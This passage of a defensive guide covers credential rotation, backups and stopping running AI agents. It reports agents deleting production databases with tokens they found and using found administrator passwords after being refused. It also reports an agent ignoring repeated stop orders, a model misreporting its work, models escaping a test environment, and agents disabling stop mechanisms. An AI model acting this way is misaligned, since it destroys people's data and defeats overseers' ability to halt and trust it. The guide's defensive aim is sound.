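| 4. Have a person sign in by an independent route | The login fails | Repair the access while the old key still works |
| 5. Switch off the old key and wait | The forgotten program stops working | Switch the old key on again |
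| 6. Delete the old key | A program that runs once a year stops working | Issue a new key, if anyone still can |

The old key can't be recovered after step 6. AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys* confirms that an administrator can reactivate a key that is switched off but can't recover a deleted one. Losing the key is usually only a nuisance, because an administrator can issue another. Access is permanently lost only if nobody with the right to issue keys can still sign in, which step 4 is meant to rule out.

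An independent route is a fresh login that depends on neither the agent nor the key being replaced. A browser window that is already signed in is not a valid test, because it may keep working until the session ends even if a new login would fail. The person should also do something that requires administrator rights, such as creating and deleting a test key.

The wait in step 5 should be longer than the longest gap between uses. AWS shows when a key was last used, but a monthly payroll program may still need a key it hasn't used for 29 days. Tenable, a security company, advises switching the old key off before deleting it, even if the record shows no recent use. If the payroll program fails, reactivating the key gets it running again, but employees will still be paid late, so someone should check such programs by hand in step 3.

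An agent can easily take these steps in the wrong order. AWS allows two keys per user, and anyone who already has two must delete one before creating a third. An agent told to rotate a key may hit this limit and delete a key to make room, taking the irreversible step first. It makes sense to let the agent prepare the first three steps but have a person test the login and approve the deletion.

Passwords are harder to change safely because an account usually has only one. A reset makes the old password useless as soon as the new one exists, so there is no period when both work and mistakes can be found. In the login example, the safe way would have been to create a second administrator account and have the engineer test it before anyone changed the first account's password.

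If a key is stolen, leaving it active while programs move to the new one gives the thief more time to use it. Google Cloud recommends rotating a compromised key immediately. That should usually mean disabling the old key at once, even though some programs will stop working. Deletion can still wait, because the thief can't use a disabled key.

Google Cloud advises against using keys with an expiry date for rotation, because they can cause outages if nobody replaces them in time. An expiry date is much riskier when a person has to remember it than when software renews the credential. The advice to use short-lived credentials therefore suits systems such as AWS roles, which issue temporary credentials that expire and renew automatically.

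### Changing a role or a second login factor

The same order works for other access changes. Suppose an organisation is replacing its administrator and also wants staff to use security keys (small devices that prove who is signing in) instead of a phone app for multi-factor login.

| Step | New administrator | New login factor |
|---|---|---|
| Add the new access | Give the successor the administrator role | Have each administrator register a security key |
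| Keep the old access | Leave the current administrator's role in place | Keep accepting the phone app |
| Test a fresh login | The successor signs in, then grants and removes a test role | An administrator signs in using only the security key |
| Wait | The successor does the job for two weeks | A small group has to use security keys |
| Retire the old access | Remove the old administrator's role | Require security keys for everyone and drop the app |
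| Point of no return | Nobody who remains can assign roles | Nobody who can change the login policy can sign in |

A removed role is normally easy to restore because another administrator can assign it again, unless the role was taken from the last administrator. Entra blocks deletion of the last Global Administrator account, but Microsoft warns that someone can still delete or disable the account on the organisation's own servers, from which Entra may copy its accounts.

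Microsoft also describes a lockout in which every administrator account still exists. To reduce risk, an organisation makes its top roles "eligible", so that administrators must activate them when needed, and requires approval for each activation. If it names no approvers, only people with an active top role can approve requests. Since no one has an active role yet, no one can approve the first activation. An agent told to "remove standing administrator access" could cause this lockout through a series of changes that each look like good security.

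Requiring a new login factor can lock out many people at once. If the policy takes effect before administrators have registered their security keys, they may be able to withdraw it only from a session that is still open. The administrator who applies the policy should therefore stay signed in until a colleague has signed in with a new login.

The old factor can also fail when it is needed. Microsoft gives the example of a mobile network outage when administrators have registered only phone calls and text messages. Providers can change login requirements too. From 15 October 2024, Microsoft required multi-factor login for its main administration websites, and NVISO (2024) warned that this included emergency accounts. An organisation that had locked a long password in a safe and forgotten about it could have found out during an emergency that the password was no longer enough.

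### Emergency access accounts

An emergency access account is a separately guarded administrator account for use only when normal access fails. It's also called a "break-glass" account. Microsoft's current documentation recommends at least two, with these properties:

- Each has the Global Administrator role permanently, so nobody has to approve its activation.
- Each uses a different login method from the everyday administrator accounts and doesn't rely on another company's or system's login service.
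- The organisation exempts both from policies that could block a login.
- The login devices sit in fireproof safes in separate places, and several authorised people can reach them.
- Every use sends an alert to other administrators.
- Staff test the accounts at least every 90 days, and again when the relevant staff change.

The account is dangerous in an agent's hands because it has full control and is exempt from many of the checks that might stop a suspicious login. If its password is in a secrets store that the agent can search, a single login error could lead the agent to look there. A hardware security key in a safe is much better, because there's no text for the agent to find.

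An agent could also delete the account during a cleanup, because an account with no owner, no sign-ins for months and the highest possible rights looks like one a security review should remove. Microsoft requires that automated cleanup never remove the account's credential for lack of use. The agent also needs to be unable to change the account, the group that exempts it from login policies, or the alert that reports when the account is used. The 90-day test should cover all of these protections.

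A software identity can serve as a second emergency route. *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account* (2025) recommends one whose private key never leaves a hardware device. This protects the existing key, but someone who controls the identity may be able to add a new one. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw, since patched, that let people with a role meant for managing agents take over other software identities in Entra and add their own credentials. A software identity is therefore a useful addition to the accounts in the safe, but a poor replacement for them.

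### Changes that revert unless someone confirms them

Network engineers have long faced a version of this problem. They often configure a router through the same network connection it controls, so one bad setting can cut them off from the device they need to repair. In the mailing-list discussion *junos config commit question* (2022), the engineer Jay Hennigan pointed out to Owen DeLong that a command to restore the old settings doesn't help if you can no longer reach the router to type it.

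The `commit confirmed` command on Juniper's network devices solves this by making reversal the default. Juniper's *Commit the Configuration* describes how it works:

1. The engineer enters the new settings and types `commit confirmed`.
2. The device saves the old settings, activates the new ones and starts a timer, which runs for 10 minutes unless the engineer chooses another time.
3. If the engineer can still reach the device, they confirm the change with a second command, and it becomes permanent.
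4. If no confirmation arrives in time, the device restores the old settings by itself.

If the engineer accidentally blocks their own address, the connection drops and they can't confirm the change. After ten minutes, the device undoes it and they can sign in again. Nobody has to notice the fault, understand it or drive to the building. The timer runs on the device, so it doesn't depend on the connection that failed.

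The drawback is that a good change disappears if someone forgets to confirm it. One engineer in the same discussion complained that the device beeps only after it has reverted the change. DeLong replied that a single command restores the lost settings, which makes this mistake easier to fix than a lockout.

An organisation could protect role and login-policy changes in the same way. A small program would save the current assignments, apply the change and restore the old state unless an administrator confirmed within ten minutes. The program would need powerful rights, so the agent must not be able to control it or cancel its timer. It would also have to work with reversible steps, because it could reactivate a key that an agent had switched off but couldn't restore a deleted one.

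The most important choice is who confirms the change. Juniper offers the same feature to automated management programs, and *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* gives the same default of 600 seconds. In an older release of Juniper's network management software, another program could supply the confirmation. An agent that can confirm its own change may check that its own access works and make the change permanent while every human is locked out. A person should confirm the change from a fresh login, because the timer is there to protect human access.

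### What restoring a permission leaves behind

Removing a role restores the earlier permissions but doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. If nobody had blocked the role in the billing case, and an engineer had noticed and removed it 20 minutes later, someone could already have used it to read customer records, copy source code or send files to an outside service. A timer that removes the role after ten minutes has the same weakness.

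Santos-Grueiro says the guarantees of the commit-time check described earlier don't cover information that has already leaked, because checking later writes can't affect it. The scale Anthropic used to grade harm in Claude Code sessions lists leaking a company's entire source code as an example of a 10 out of 10, meaning irreversible harm to the whole company.

Some access can outlast the role that granted it. An administrator role may let its holder read other passwords and keys, which still work after the role is gone. It may also let them create new accounts. Besides removing the role, the engineer has to end any open sessions, look for new accounts and keys, and replace every secret the role could read.

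The engineer can narrow this work only if a log shows what the agent read. Many logs record reads in less detail than changes, and without a record of reads the engineer has to assume that the agent saw everything the role could access. Giving the agent its own identity should make its entries easy to find, but Microsoft has listed it as a known issue that Entra's audit logs don't distinguish agent identities from others. An organisation should test whether it can pick out an agent's reads before giving the agent access to anything confidential.

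## Keeping deleted data and backups recoverable

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent used a token meant for managing web addresses. PocketOS got its data back only because its hosting company, Railway, still had a copy that PocketOS couldn't see.

### How PocketOS lost its database

Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Events went in this order:

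1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is Railway's name for the storage attached to a service.
3. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. The token had access to the whole account.
4. It sent Railway a single request. Nine seconds later the production database was gone.

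Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but 30 hours later he still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, though the payment system was still billing them.

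Published accounts disagree about the date of the deletion. Crane wrote on 25 April that it happened "yesterday afternoon", which makes it Friday 24 April. A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

The more important disagreement is about the backups. Crane reported that they were deleted with the volume because Railway stored them inside it, and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) repeats this. Abdelwahab said that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps its own offsite "disaster backups". Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data within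 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane confirmed this.

The two accounts are compatible. When Crane wrote his post, PocketOS had no recent backup that it could find or restore, even if Railway still held one. Railway's statements don't make clear which copy it used.

Other customers had little reason to count on such a rescue. Ten days before the PocketOS deletion, Railway's automated support told a customer that Railway had no snapshots beyond those the customer had configured, according to the thread *Volume accidentally overwritten*, by mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026). Either that answer was wrong or the disaster backups weren't available for ordinary accidents. Crane's post, by contrast, had millions of views and reached the chief executive.

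### One deletion with two different rules

Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard, but a deletion made through its programming interface took effect immediately, with no undo option.

On 13 April, a Railway customer found two volumes attached in the same place, tried to fix the conflict through the programming interface, and deleted the one with the production data. In the resulting thread, *Postgress volume lost*, by antjanlaban (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. PocketOS lost its database because of the same gap 11 days later.

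Railway had applied the delay when people deleted data by clicking buttons, but not when scripts sent deletion requests. It was reasonable to guess that people were the ones who would make careless mistakes, until agents began sending requests the same way scripts do. A delay is much safer inside the service that stores the data, where it applies to every deletion, however it is requested.

Railway has now done this, announcing in *Changelog #0288* that deletions through the programming interface also keep the volume for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays deletion of the backups too. But wiping a volume still bypasses the delay. The thread *Production Data Loss*, by muckenhammer-create (2026), records that Railway's support told a customer in May 2026 that a deleted volume has the 48-hour window but that there is "no path forward" for a wiped one. Railway also still warns in its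 documentation page *Backups* that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

### Soft delete works only if someone notices

Soft delete hides data immediately but keeps it recoverable for a set period. The NCSC, in *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, recommends it as a default and says customer accounts shouldn't be able to delete the hidden data. The guidance is meant to protect against criminals, but an agent with an administrator's credential can do the same damage by accident.

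Like any delay, soft delete fails if the period ends before anyone notices the deletion. PocketOS lost its volume on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have expired before Monday. The NCSC wants the delay to match how often someone checks the system, and alerts that still arrive if the organisation's own systems are down.

People can also miss the recovery window because the software gives little notice of it. One Railway customer deleted an old volume, saw it still listed, and kept trying to delete it. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon explains that the first deletion had worked, but the success message didn't mention the 48-hour window and the dashboard didn't show the volume. The link to undo the deletion came only by email. If the agent also manages that mailbox, it might archive the email before anyone reads it.

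Getting a website working again doesn't cancel a pending deletion, so somebody has to check for one. Another customer reattached a volume after an accidental deletion, and the website came back. But Railway's system was still set to erase the volume on 12 August unless someone used the emailed link, according to egartei5's thread *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how much difference a built-in undo makes. They gave four small open-weight models ordinary and hazardous tasks on nine database systems and counted the runs in which rows the agent had no reason to touch were lost or altered. The results below are for four of the systems with their standard settings.

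| Database system | Runs with protected rows lost, out of 432 | Runs with rows still lost after any built-in undo |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Cassandra | 62 | 0 |
| ClickHouse | 68 | 18 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 59 |
| MySQL | 66 | 66 |

Cassandra saves a snapshot before any command that empties or removes a table. ClickHouse keeps a removed table for 480 seconds but has no undo for an emptied table. The researchers ran the recovery seconds after each mistake, so anyone who took ten minutes to notice would have lost ClickHouse's removed tables as well. Cassandra's snapshots don't cover edits to individual rows, and in separate runs with a restricted account, one such edit permanently lost data.

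Larger models might make these mistakes less often, so the first column is a poor guide to what a current commercial agent would do. The second column depends much more on the database, because Cassandra takes its snapshot no matter who sends the command.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Two months before the PocketOS incident, Alexey Grigorev lost the production systems of DataTalks.Club, a platform for data courses, along with two and a half years of students' work. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, in Grigorev's newsletter alexeyondata, gives a full timeline.

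Grigorev used Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description and keeps a state file listing the resources it manages. On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev began a deployment from a new computer but had left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and started to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent, Claude Code, to delete only the duplicates.

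Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one. It then proposed running `terraform destroy`, saying this was cleaner than deleting things one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded sensible and let the agent run the command. But the state file now listed the production systems, so the command deleted those, including the database.

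The automatic snapshots disappeared too. The event log still showed that morning's backup, but nothing opened when Grigorev clicked on it. AWS support found a snapshot that customers couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. As with PocketOS, the data survived because the provider had a copy that the agent couldn't access.

Grigorev then made several changes:

- New backups sit outside Terraform's control, with further copies in S3, an AWS storage service, which keeps earlier versions of deleted files.
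- Both Terraform and AWS now refuse to delete the database until someone turns off a protection setting.
- The state file is in shared storage instead of on one laptop.
- Every night, software restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it.
- The agent no longer runs Terraform commands. Grigorev reads each plan and runs the commands by hand.

The nightly restore is probably the best of these, because it would reveal a missing or unusable backup within a day. It also deletes the previous night's test database only after the new one has passed. But the test only counts the rows in one table, so it could pass even if other tables were empty.

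### Locks, fixed retention and separate copies

Grigorev's protection setting is a deletion lock, which prevents a service from deleting something until somebody switches the lock off. It would have stopped the careless `terraform destroy`. But as Grigorev acknowledges, a command can switch the lock off, so switching it off should require a credential that the agent doesn't have.

A lock on a database also usually leaves its contents editable. Kaya and colleagues saw agents use a similar gap when asked to free disk space under an account that couldn't remove or empty tables. In 6 of 36 runs on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, the agents were refused and then deleted rows from the same table instead.

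Fixed retention is stronger because the service blocks anyone from deleting or altering a backup before a set date. Some products also have a weaker mode that lets chosen administrators override the date, so a buyer should check whether the restriction applies even to the highest-level administrator.

Fixed retention rules keep or delete backups regardless of whether the data in them is good. If an agent corrupts a database on Monday, the backups from Tuesday onwards preserve the corruption. The NCSC recommends keeping backups for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number, because a burst of bad copies can push out the good ones. An agent could easily cause such a burst. For example, if a service keeps only its ten latest backups and an agent makes one before each of 12 failed repairs, the last copy from before the trouble is deleted.

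Keeping a copy under a separate account protects it from a credential that controls everything in the first account. The experiment by Kaya and colleagues showed the need for this. Its planted data included a backup of the orders table next to the original. Of the 392 runs with permanent loss under standard settings, 215 lost protected rows only from that backup. In 154 of those, the task was to remove everything not on a list of tables, and the backup wasn't on the list. In the other 61, the agents were trying to free disk space, and a large table that no program uses is an obvious candidate for deletion.

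These agents made an ordinary mistake. A backup is rarely used, so it looks like clutter to anyone who judges files by use, and it should be kept where a clean-up can't reach it. The UK's Department for Education suggests write-once cloud storage, or an encrypted drive that someone updates monthly and otherwise keeps offline. The copy on the drive is very hard for an agent to delete, but it can be a month old.

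Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* advises customers to export regular copies of their database to storage that would survive the loss of the whole project. But its instructions have the customer create that storage in the same project, although they also allow a store outside Railway. The outside store is a much better choice, because a token like the one at PocketOS might reach both the database and the copy if they share an account.

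The separate account's password must also be kept where the agent can't get it. In Kaya and colleagues' restricted runs, agents came across an administrator's password 106 times and used it 24 times, mostly after the database had refused a command. The NCSC's strictest option avoids this problem by letting no customer account delete backups. A customer who needs to delete a backup has to arrange it with the backup company through a separate channel agreed in advance.

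### Why destroying a key can destroy every backup

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A cloud service often encrypts each file with its own data key, then encrypts all the data keys with one master key held in a separate key service. To read a file, the cloud service first uses the master key to decrypt that file's data key.

If someone destroys the master key, nobody can unlock the data keys. An organisation could then have 30 intact backups in three countries, all under fixed retention, and be unable to read any of them. Retention rules don't prevent this because they protect the backup files, not the keys. The backups may still look normal in the dashboard, so the damage can go unnoticed until a restore fails.

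Key management services therefore commonly make customers schedule a key's destruction and wait. AWS has long required a wait of at least seven days, during which an administrator can cancel the destruction. This has the same weakness as soft delete, since the wait expires whether or not anyone has read the alert. Disabling the key first helps, as it does in key rotation. But this won't expose a backup's dependence on the key if nobody has opened that backup for a year, so someone also has to check which backups need the key.

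An agent shouldn't be able to schedule an encryption key's destruction or shorten the waiting period before it. The NCSC suggests keeping a paper copy of the master key in a safe, which works only if the key service lets the customer export the key. Using different keys for the live database and its separate backup limits the damage if one key is destroyed, provided the agent can't control both.

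### Remove recovery options last

All of these protections are easier to use if people remove an old recovery method only after the new arrangement has worked and has a tested recovery method of its own. Key rotation, described earlier, follows this order by keeping the old key until everyone can use the new one.

Suppose a shop wants an agent to move its customer database to a new server.

| Step | Who does it | What to confirm before going on |
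|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the old database to a separate account | A backup service with its own credential | The copy is complete, and the agent can't delete it or its key |
| 2. Restore the copy on a spare server | The agent | Row counts match and recent orders are there |
| 3. Move the data and connect the shop to the new database | The agent, after approval | Customers can sign in and buy things |
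| 4. Back up the new database and test a restore | The backup service and the agent | The new database no longer relies on the old one for recovery |
| 5. Disconnect the old database but keep it | A person | Two weeks pass, including the monthly billing run, and nothing fails |
| 6. Delete the old database | A person, with a credential the agent never holds | The soft-delete period ends and nobody has needed the data |
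| 7. Let the copy from step 1 expire | The backup service, on a date set in advance | Nothing; this is the point of no return for the old data |

Step 2 is easy to skip because a completed backup looks like success. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and the backups saved only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). A test restore can reveal such gaps while the original still exists. Railway advises recording how long the restore takes and how old the copy is. From these, the owner can estimate how long an outage would last and how much recent work would be lost.

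The spare server in step 2 is a precaution. Railway's instructions are to restore the copy to a temporary database on the same server as the live one, then run a command to delete the temporary database. A person can do this safely with some care, but an agent that got the database's name wrong would delete the live one.

Step 4 matters because a new database starts with no recovery history. Railway's point-in-time recovery can restore a database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks, but no earlier than the first full backup after the customer turns it on. If the shop deleted the old database on the first day, it might have no copy from before a mistake made that morning.

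In step 5, disconnecting the old database helps confirm that it is the old one. The customer who deleted the wrong Railway volume on 13 April had two attached to the same service and picked the one in use. If they had disconnected it first, they would probably have seen the production data disappear from the service while they could still reattach the volume. During the two-week wait, new orders go only to the new database, so switching back gets harder each day.

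Official instructions don't always follow this order. Google Cloud's *About backups* gives three steps for moving a storage volume's backups to a vault that uses the customer's own encryption key: disconnect the volume from the old vault, delete all its existing backups there, and connect it to the new vault. An agent that followed these steps exactly would leave the volume with no backup in either vault. The customer should make a separate copy first, and a person should approve the deletion.

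Kaya and colleagues also ran scripted mistakes, without any model, on four common database systems. With no backup, 68 of 80 mistakes permanently destroyed protected rows, but none did with the minimum backup that each system's maker documents. This is the best case, because they made the backup just before the mistake, with no real work in between. The result still shows that the standard recovery methods work when someone has set them up. On MySQL and MariaDB, however, an administrator account created by the mistake survived the restore, and someone would have to remove it by hand.

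### What keeping copies costs

Storage is usually the smallest cost. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte per month for the storage it recommends for exported copies. At that price, thirty daily copies of 100 gigabytes each would cost $45 a month, which is little for a shop that depends on the data. An organisation with a thousand times as much data would pay $45,000 a month and would want to keep fewer full copies. Grigorev now pays AWS 10% more for faster support, bought while the database was missing.

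Deletion delays also get in the way of legitimate work. In the anonymous thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer on the free plan deleted a service and couldn't install a replacement, because the old volume still counted towards the storage limit. Support replied that customers had no way to force the deletion. A button that skips the wait would also let an agent skip it when trying to free space. A provider could avoid most of the trouble by not counting data awaiting deletion towards the limit.

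The conflict with privacy law is harder to settle. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many cases require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay. A 48-hour soft delete hardly interferes with this right, but a backup that nobody can alter for a year might, because the organisation can't remove one person's records from it.

Shorter retention helps, and an organisation has to choose the period carefully before applying a lock it can't undo. It can also keep a minimal list of erasure requests and reapply them after every restore, so erased customer data doesn't reappear in the live system. The data still stays in the backup until the backup expires, and whether that is acceptable depends on the law and the reason for keeping the copy.

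Another approach is to encrypt each person's records with a separate key and destroy that key when the person asks for erasure. This makes the records unreadable in every backup, including the unalterable ones. The keys need their own backups, which must expire fairly soon, because restoring a destroyed key would make the erased records readable again. An agent that handles erasure requests would need strict limits, since destroying the wrong person's key could be as permanent as deleting every copy of their records.

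## Stopping an agent that is already running

Summer Yue is the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, according to Krebs on Security (2026). In February 2026, she asked an agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to do anything until she said so. It began deleting her emails anyway. The agent was running on her Mac mini, and she was sending it instructions from her phone through a messaging app.

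The software blogger Willison (2026) described the screenshots that Yue posted. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going, and a note in one of its commands reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it hadn't stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

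### A stop that the agent has to read

Yue explained that the agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation and lost her instruction in the process. This explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it ignored three later orders to stop.

A model reads only the text that the harness includes in its next request. OpenClaw may have held Yue's messages until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have read them and carried on. A stop command sent as a message works only if the harness delivers it promptly and the model then obeys it.

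Yue could have stopped the agent from anywhere, including a phone, if ordinary code in the harness had recognised the word "stop" and refused the next tool call.

Whether a model obeys can also change with an update. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it would push ahead with a task without asking permission. It did worse on this than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. An organisation that has tested typed stop messages on one version therefore can't assume the next version will obey them.

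The damage may have been less serious than Yue made it sound. One of the agent's commands was meant to move old messages to the trash, where Gmail keeps them for 30 days. She probably had only minutes to stop the run but weeks to recover those emails.

### Six levers and one payment

A person can cut off a running agent at several places, and each leaves different things running. In an invented example, a furniture shop has an agent that pays suppliers. On Friday afternoon it has 60 invoices to pay. It has put ten in a queue that runs overnight and is sending the other 50 straight to the shop's bank. The bank accepts each order within a second but sends the money at 4 p.m. A second agent on another computer checks deliveries and can also order payments.

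At 3:40 p.m. the bookkeeper notices that the latest payment, for £8,000, is going to an account number from a forged email. By then the bank has accepted 25 payment orders, including this one.

| Lever | What it stops | What continues | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new tool calls | The first agent's other 25 payments | Orders the bank has accepted; the overnight queue; the second agent, if it has its own harness | Anyone with access to the harness's stop button |
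| End the process | The first agent's whole run | Accepted orders; the queue; programs the agent started separately; a new copy, if the computer restarts it | Someone signed in to that computer |
| Cancel queued jobs | The ten overnight payments, or an order still waiting at the bank | Whatever a job has already done; schedules that add new jobs | Whoever controls each queue |
| Revoke credentials | New payments by any agent using that credential | Accepted orders; tokens the bank doesn't recheck until they expire | The shop's administrator or the bank |
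| Cut network access | New traffic from that computer, whatever credential it uses | Changes to local files; the second agent; accepted orders | Network or security staff |
| Cut the link to the model | New decisions by every agent using that link | Scripts already running; queued and scheduled work | Whoever runs the model service, or the customer whose account pays for it |

Only one entry in this table affects the £8,000, and that is cancelling the order at the bank before 4 p.m.

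Refusing new tool calls is usually the best first step. It takes effect quickly and keeps the agent's process alive, so the bookkeeper can inspect the agent's records and let it resume later. But it doesn't stop a script the agent has already launched, such as one that loops through a whole inbox. The harness approves only the call that launches the script, not each step within it, so the stop has to cancel the script too.

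A person can stop an agent by ending its process, as Yue did. She was right to end all of the processes, because an agent can start other programs. But this requires access to the machine, and a server set up to restart crashed programs may start the agent again within seconds.

Closing an app can delay a scheduled task without cancelling it. Willison (2026) quotes a limitation of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. If the app is closed when a task is due, Cowork skips the task, then runs it automatically once someone reopens the app. A person who closes the app to stop a faulty task could restart it by reopening the app to find out what went wrong, so they should switch off the schedule first.

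Cancelling jobs requires knowing what state each one is in. Sigma2's *The Schrödinger job control facility*, a guide for scientists using shared computers, lists separate commands for cancelling a job that hasn't started, killing a running one, and aborting in an emergency. The kill command also ends the job's subjobs and removes them from the queue. This works only because the software records which subjobs belong to which job. An agent's harness needs a similar record of every sub-agent and queued task, or the person stopping the run has to search for them one by one.

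Revoking a credential affects every copy of the agent, on any machine. But if the shop cancels bank orders with the same credential that the agent uses to place them, revoking it first would leave the bookkeeper unable to cancel the £8,000 payment. Revocation can also take effect late, because a bank that accepts a 15-minute token without rechecking it could keep taking orders until 3:55 p.m.

Cutting the network stops an agent from using credentials nobody knew it had, such as the token that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file. Cutting the link to the model reaches further, because one order can halt agents on hundreds of machines. A small business can do this by cancelling the key that its agents use to call the model. But some harnesses switch to another provider when a model is unavailable, so their agents would keep running.

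### What the bookkeeper should do

The order of the steps matters because there are only 20 minutes left:

1. Press stop in the harness, which prevents the other 25 direct payments.
2. Sign in to the bank with a personal login and cancel the £8,000 order.
3. Empty the overnight queue and suspend the schedule that starts the agent.
4. Revoke the agents' credential, which also prevents the second agent from paying anyone.
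5. Compare the bank's list of orders with the shop's own records before restarting anything.

The last step deals with actions that were still in progress when the stop arrived. If the stop closed the connection before the bank replied to payment 26, the shop's records may wrongly show that invoice as unpaid. As in the Replit case, the agent's own summary isn't a safe substitute for an outside record. According to the Journal, GPT-6.1 Astra's other fault was not always telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done.

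After 4 p.m. the shop can only ask its bank to try to recover the money. Whether that works depends on the receiving bank and on whether the thief has already withdrawn the money. If the bank sent money instantly, no stop control would be fast enough, so the shop would need to require human approval before the payment.

### Halting in a safe state

Stopping an agent can also cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customers from an old billing system to a new one. For each customer, it opens an account in the new system and then closes the old one. If someone stops it just after it opens the new account for customer 4,001, that customer will have two accounts and get two bills.

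If the agent had been allowed two more seconds, every customer would have been in exactly one system, and the company could have run like that for a week while somebody worked out what had gone wrong.

Databases solve a narrower version of this problem with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the program stops partway through a transaction, the database discards the unfinished changes, so stopping the agent immediately is safe. But the billing move spans two systems, and neither can discard the other's changes. Even when only one system is involved, the protection depends on which database it uses. PostgreSQL can include most changes to a table's structure in a transaction, whereas MySQL makes each one permanent immediately.

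Finishing the current step is a bad idea when the step itself is doing the harm. Roughly, it is better to cut immediately if:

harm per second × seconds to the next safe point > cost of repairing a half-finished step

For the billing move, the left side is close to zero and the right side is a few minutes of an employee's time, so the agent should finish with that customer. Yue's agent was in a loop that would not have reached a natural stopping point until it had removed everything old from the inbox, so it was better to stop it partway. If confidential data may be leaking, or an outsider may have hijacked the agent, nobody can reliably estimate the harm per second, and it's sensible to assume it is high.

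The harness needs a rule for identifying points where it can safely stop the agent. The gap between two tool calls is an easy default, because the harness can check for a stop order before running each call. This default fails when one operation takes several calls. For example, an agent might put a shop's website into maintenance mode, alter the database, and then bring the site back. Stopping the agent after the second call would leave the site offline. A single tool that combines the three calls would be safer, with ordinary code that brings the site back even if something interrupts the work. A saga that has passed its pivot also needs ordinary code to finish it after a stop, even though the agent may start nothing new.

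Operating systems have long stopped programs in two stages. They first ask the program to finish and tidy up, then end it by force if it takes too long. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers, allows 30 seconds between the two by default. A harness can likewise let the agent's current step finish, but cut it off after a fixed time. Otherwise, a step that hangs could delay the stop forever. The agent shouldn't decide when it has reached a safe point, because that would again make the stop depend on the model.

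### Keeping the stop out of the agent's reach

Capable models have sometimes worked around restrictions that kept them from finishing a task. A stop that the agent has permission to change therefore works only if the agent complies with it.

An agent can disable a stop mechanism while doing roughly what someone asked, without trying to resist being stopped. Suppose a harness halts when it finds a file named STOP in the project folder. An agent tidying the folder might delete the file as clutter. An agent asked to find out why a service keeps shutting down might discover the stop rule and disable it, mistaking it for a bug.

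The stop should run under a separate account, preferably on a separate machine, and the agent should not have permission to edit it, delay it or restart anything it has halted. The stop also shouldn't depend on anything the agent might break by accident, such as the administrator password in the login example.

It makes sense to let many people stop an agent, because a mistaken stop usually wastes only some time. The organisation should limit restarting to someone who has checked what happened, since a mistaken restart can repeat the original damage. OpenAI took this approach on a large scale after its models got out of a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company halted all research work in which a frontier model could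 run code or use tools with internet access, then let workloads resume one at a time after checking each.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The same document, published on 18 August 2026, sets out what OpenAI's staff should do when a monitor raises an alarm during training or testing. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. Two separate limits of 30 minutes then apply:

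- OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing the activity.
- If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Under the second limit, whoever wants the run to continue has to justify it. Without such a rule, a team that isn't sure what it is looking at will be tempted to investigate a little longer while the model keeps working.

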